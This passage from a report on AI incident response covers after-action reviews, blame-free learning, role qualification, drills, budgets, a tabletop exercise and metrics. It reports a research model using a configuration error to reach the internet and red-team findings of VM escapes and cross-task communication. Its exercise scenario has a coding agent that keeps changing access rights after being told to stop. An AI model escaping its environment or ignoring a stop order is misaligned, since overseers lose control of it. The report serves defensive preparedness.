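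OpenAI's August conditions did not hold for long. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed with internet access barred. This time OpenAI had set its strongest models to attack the new environment. Their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. An attack of this kind belongs before a restart because it can reveal such weaknesses before they lead to another incident.

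In the invented case, the advisers set four conditions. The evaluation owner repairs the scoring program and the instructions. The model completes 300 runs in a sealed environment without a forbidden action, which puts the true rate below about 1%. A security engineer spends two days trying to escape that environment with the model's help. Then one team may use the model for a week under live monitoring, and any forbidden action stops its use again.

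### Running an after-action review

An after-action review should start within a week or two of the investigation closing, while people still remember what they were thinking. A long investigation also needs a review while it is still under way. *A Knowledge Management System for health emergencies* describes three kinds of review that the World Health Organization supports: one soon after an outbreak begins, one during a long emergency and one afterwards. For a six-week investigation, half a day in the second week would probably be enough for the interim review.

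The commander should take part in the review but not run it. The review will examine his decisions, and people who may work under him again will hesitate to criticise them. Because he was closely involved in the investigation, he will also tend to spend the time on whatever worried him most. Another commander from the roster who had no part in the investigation can run the review instead.

1. Before the meeting, each person spends 20 minutes writing down what surprised them and what they would change. They do this alone, so the first speaker doesn't set everyone's opinion.
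2. The facilitator and the records lead prepare a timeline from the log, showing what each person knew at the time.
3. The facilitator opens the meeting by explaining who will read the notes and what nobody may use them for.
4. The group answers four questions, which *Advancing rapid adaptation for urgent public health crises* sets out: what should have happened under the existing procedures, what did happen, what went well and why, and what could be better and how. The most junior people speak first.
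5. The group chooses no more than five changes. Each gets an owner, a date and a test that will show whether it works.
6. Someone outside the owners' departments checks the changes after 30 and 90 days.

In the invented case, the first night's handover note included an instruction for the shift to call a cloud provider before 07:00 for a copy of its network logs. Everyone was busy with the seventh copy of the model, and nobody remembered the call until 07:20, by which time the logs were gone.

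In advocacy-inquiry, a facilitator states an observation and an opinion, then asks for the other person's view. For example, the facilitator might say to the deputy commander, "Nobody rang before seven. I think the note made that easy to miss. How did it look to you?" *Helping healthcare teams to debrief effectively* analysed 50 video-recorded debriefs and found that this technique prompted more reflection.

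The deputy points out that no one was assigned the call in the note. The group changes the form so that every promise has an alarm and the name of the person responsible, and tests the new form at the next exercise. Telling people to be more careful with promises would be useless, because everyone was already trying to be careful.

### Do reviews improve performance?

The best-known evidence on debriefs is *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), in which Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 teams and individuals. Debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average, or 21% when three unusually large results are excluded.

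The 25% refers to a gain in rank, not a 25% drop in mistakes. The underlying effect is 0.67 standard deviations, which would move an average team from the middle of the ranking to above about 75% of teams that held no debrief.

The result also comes from conditions rather different from those of an investigation. The debriefs lasted 18 minutes on average, and only six of the 46 samples came from real work, though debriefs helped about as much there as in simulations once outliers were removed. Many of the studies did not assign people at random. The studies also measured how the participants themselves performed afterwards. An investigation team disbands, so most of the benefit of its debrief has to reach other people through changed procedures.

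Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found gains of 27% from reviews with a facilitator and 10% from reviews without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies and found a slightly larger average effect of 0.79. Reviews worked best when teams led them and focused on the team's performance, or when people led their own review with an objective record such as video. The case for an outside facilitator after a serious incident therefore rests more on the commander's conflict of interest than on these averages. At the end of a shift, a lead can run a ten-minute debrief herself, as AHRQ recommends in *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, a guide for American healthcare teams.

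Public health has much less evidence about after action reviews. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* concludes that the method is promising but that direct evidence from public health responses was not yet available. In *A conceptual learning analysis of paired after action and intra action reviews*, Brennan and Abimbola (2024) looked for countries that had reviewed the same emergency twice, to see whether the first review had changed anything, and found three publicly available pairs of reviews.

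Nigeria's example is the most useful. After an outbreak of Lassa fever in 2016 and 2017, reviewers asked for better supplies, laboratory support and isolation facilities. A year later, a second review reported that drugs and vehicles were available, a national testing procedure was in place, and treatment centres had trained teams. The share of patients who died fell from 28.7% to 25%, but many other things could explain a difference that small. The evidence also comes from the reviews themselves, and health officials had a reason to report progress.

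Brennan and Abimbola think follow-through depends on who takes part, how narrow the topic is, how much time people have and how much pressure the health system is under. Ireland appointed a group to carry out the recommendations of its COVID-19 review, and several were in progress when *A methodological approach to intra-action reviews* was published. A developer can have its permanent response staff carry out the recommendations, since the people who wrote them will have returned to their own work.

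### Why agencies relearn the same lessons

For *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) read reports on major American disasters and spent a day with eleven senior incident managers. The managers named command, communications, planning, resources and public relations as the five areas that repeatedly go wrong. A chief from Oklahoma City thought his department had learned from the 1995 bombing, until the next incident brought "the same problems all over again".

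According to Donahue and Tuohy, an agency learns by identifying a lesson, working out the cause, designing a new procedure, practising it and then making it routine. Agencies tend to stop before they practise the procedure, partly because writing the report already feels like learning. Under stress, people then return to what they did before.

Their study was exploratory, with no formal coding of the reports, and eleven people is a small group. Some problems may also recur because they are hard, rather than because agencies failed to learn. Communication will probably come up in every report on a large disaster, however much it has improved.

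Still, they give a useful example of fast learning. Within 18 months of the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, police special weapons teams throughout the country had changed how they respond to an active shooter. The managers credited public pressure, a police department's admission that it had handled the attack badly, and a network that sent the new procedure to every force. AI developers faced plenty of public pressure in 2026, but they have no such network for response procedures. The Frontier Model Forum could build one fairly cheaply.

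### Learning without blame

Fear of punishment makes reports vaguer. Managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study said that agencies protected themselves by cutting so much detail that readers could no longer act on the lesson. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cannot show how much damage blame does, because they counted only non-punitive reviews as debriefs.

American wildfire agencies deal with this by keeping several kinds of review apart.

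| Form | Who runs it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| After-action review | The crew, often on the same day | Deciding what to do differently tomorrow |
| Facilitated learning analysis | A facilitator from outside the unit, after an accident or a near miss | Understanding how events looked to the people involved, and telling others |
| Serious accident investigation | An appointed team, usually after a death | Establishing facts and causes |
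| Administrative or criminal inquiry | Managers, inspectors or police | Deciding whether somebody broke a rule or a law |

The separation is imperfect. Four firefighters died in the Thirtymile Fire in Washington State in 2001, and prosecutors later charged the incident commander with manslaughter and with making false statements to investigators. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges of making false statements. After a case like that, a promise that a review is only for learning is less convincing, and a firefighter may reasonably want a lawyer before answering questions.

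A developer should hold a learning review and a separate conduct review. The learning review is for the people who did the work, and the developer promises not to use what they say there to discipline them. The board or an outside investigator runs the conduct review, using the log and separate interviews. The facilitator of the learning review should not promise full confidentiality, because a court may still demand the notes.

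A blame-free review should not be the only review, because on its own it would protect executives as well as engineers. An engineer who misjudges an alert at three in the morning should be able to say so without losing her job. An executive who approved running a test without monitoring to save a week should have to explain that to the board, and anyone who deletes a transcript should expect to be disciplined.

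### Qualifying people for the roles

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts. Participants complained that AI incident response "exists on paper only". They said staff had never trained on the plans, or had trained too long ago to remember them. The meeting predates the incidents of 2026, and the summary does not present these views as a consensus, but nothing the companies have published since shows that staff regularly practise the plans.

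Wildfire agencies qualify people by watching them work. A trainee gets a *position task book* listing the tasks of a role, and an experienced person signs off each task after observing the trainee do it on an actual incident. The agency then certifies the trainee and issues an incident qualification card, or red card, that shows the roles the holder may fill. Most qualifications lapse if the holder goes five years without doing the job.

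A task book for commanders at an AI developer might contain ten tasks, such as announcing a transfer of command, giving a ten-minute briefing, writing an objective that somebody can check, and refusing a premature restart. A qualification card would list the holder's roles, when she last performed each one, and the systems she can access. One year without performing a role is a more sensible limit than five, which is much too long in this field.

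The main difficulty is that developers have far fewer incidents to practise on than fire agencies, which have thousands of fires. A developer would therefore have to count ordinary outages and exercises as experience, though every commander should have led at least one real response. Colleagues can also be generous when signing off tasks, so two people should sign for the most important ones.

### What drills change

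American hospitals generally have to hold emergency exercises twice a year. Research on these drills mostly finds that participants know the plan better afterwards and feel more confident, and that drills expose practical faults such as wrong phone numbers. Few studies track how hospitals then perform in a real disaster, so there is little evidence on whether drills improve outcomes for patients. The Heidelberg exercise likewise exposed a practical fault, confusion over roles among people who had already been trained.

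Drills are worth holding just to find faults, provided that someone fixes the faults. The managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study complained that evaluators in agencies' exercises criticise people for missing a correct answer that is never revealed. They also said that many responders miss exercises because they are on another shift, and that simplified procedures hide how long things really take. They wanted fewer exercises with narrower aims.

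A developer should announce the aim of each exercise beforehand, vary the day and time, and have people actually do the slow parts. If the plan says that the cause lead opens last night's transcripts, she should open them, even if it takes 40 minutes to find out who can grant permission.

### Access and time agreed in advance

Getting permission to access systems is often the slowest part of an investigation. A developer can set up emergency accounts that give each role access to the logs, transcripts and controls it needs. Opening an account alerts the security team, and the access expires after 24 hours. People on call should test their accounts once a month, because permissions can break when somebody reorganises a system.

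Managers have to agree to the time as well. A one-page agreement could allow each person 50 hours a year for training and up to ten working days for a real investigation, with a central budget to pay for staff to cover their usual work. Without this agreement, busy managers will cancel the training hours first. The company should also count this work in performance reviews, or its best people will avoid it.

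### A year's programme

The following programme is for a large developer with a pool of 40 people, eight for each of five roles: commander, containment lead, cause lead, records lead and liaison officer. Two permanent staff run the programme.

| When | Activity | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| January | Ten people write the plan, the delegation letter and the access lists, at 12 hours each | 120 |
| February and March | Forty people take an eight-hour course | 320 |
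| Every month | Forty people answer a test page and open their emergency accounts, at half an hour each | 240 |
| Every quarter | A two-hour tabletop exercise. Each person attends two a year (160 hours), and preparation takes 80 | 240 |
| All year | Task books: 12 hours for each trainee and 4 for an observer | 640 |
| September | An unannounced four-hour drill for 30 people, with 60 hours of preparation | 180 |
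| November | Ten people check which changes from past reviews work, at eight hours each | 80 |
| | Total for borrowed staff | 1,820 |
| All year | Two permanent staff at 1,800 hours each | 3,600 |
| | Total | 5,420 |

This comes to about 46 hours for each member of the pool, and $1.6 million in all at $300 an hour, excluding on-call pay. If the company expects one $20 million incident every two years, the programme would pay for itself by reducing that loss by about a sixth. Nobody has shown that training achieves this, but the target seems modest, since one early pause could prevent most of the damage.

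A company with 50 staff is too small to fill eight places for each role, but it can train six people: two for command, two for containment and two for finding the cause. One of the six can also keep the records.

| Activity | Hours |
|---|---|
| Three people write a two-page plan and a delegation letter, at four hours each | 12 |
| Six people train for three hours | 18 |
| Six people spend 15 minutes a month testing pages and access | 18 |
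| Eight people hold two 90-minute exercises, with six hours of preparation | 30 |
| Eight people spend half a day reviewing an incident, or the second exercise if there was none | 32 |
| One person arranges a contract with an outside security firm | 10 |
| Total | 120 |

That is $36,000, or a little over 0.1% of the staff's working time. Short reviews are a respectable practice. *Rising through the pandemic* notes that Europe's disease control agency developed a one-day format for emergencies in which people have little time. A small company has two problems that training won't solve. It can't have an expert on duty every night, so its systems should stop a run automatically when nobody answers a page. It also has nobody who wasn't involved in the incident to lead a review, but two small companies could lend each other a facilitator.

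### A tabletop exercise in 90 minutes

In this exercise, six people play the commander, the containment lead, the cause lead, the records lead, the lawyer and the product director. The facilitator reveals each stage only when its time comes.

| Minute | New information | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is Friday, 16:40. A customer writes that your coding agent kept changing access rights after an employee told it to stop. Your support staff think the customer misread the log | Decide whether to declare an incident, and who commands |
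| 12 | Monitoring shows the same pattern at three other customers. Your own engineers use this agent too | Decide what to pause and whom to warn |
| 25 | The first customer's logs expire at midnight. The engineer who knows how to save them is on a plane | Find another way to save them |
| 37 | A researcher blames Tuesday's update. The product director wants to restore the old version and switch the agent back on tonight | Ask for evidence, and establish who can approve a restart |
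| 50 | The first customer's trouble began on Monday, before the update. A journalist has a screenshot | Revise the explanation, and agree what the company can say |
| 62 | The clock jumps to 01:00, and the commander must go home | Hand over within ten minutes |
| 72 | The scenario ends | The new commander lists the open items from memory, and the group answers the four review questions |

The update is included to mislead the team. If they accept the researcher's explanation at minute 37, they may restart an agent whose fault existed before the update. The facilitator should tell the group beforehand that some information will be wrong, so that the exercise tests whether they check claims rather than whether they trust the facilitator.

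After a real incident, the company can base its next exercise on its own review of the incident. The World Health Organization has a format for this that combines a review of the response with a tabletop exercise on what might happen next.

### What to measure

The targets below are guesses for a first year, which a company should adjust once it has its own results.

| Measure | How to count it | First target |
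|---|---|---|
| Time to a named commander | From the alert to the announcement in the incident channel | 15 minutes by day, 30 at night |
| Time to a pause | From the alert until the last affected run stops | 60 minutes |
| Time to evidence | From the cause lead's request until she opens the right transcripts | 20 minutes |
| Open items that survive a handover | The facilitator lists them beforehand and counts how many the new commander can name | 90% |
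| Pages answered | Share of unannounced test pages that someone answers within ten minutes | 95% |
| Changes that work | Share of changes from reviews that somebody has tested within 90 days | 80% |

Scores from small samples can be misleading. If a new commander names 17 of 20 open items, the score is 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Four exercises a year can reveal a serious weakness but are too few to show that this year's commanders are slightly better than last year's.

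People will also improve whatever their managers reward. A team can name a commander within a minute by naming whoever is nearest, so someone should check that the person had a current card. Managers should use the results to fix the system and leave them out of individual appraisals. They should look at nights and weekends separately, because a company that answers 98% of its pages on weekdays and 70% at weekends still averages 90% over the week.
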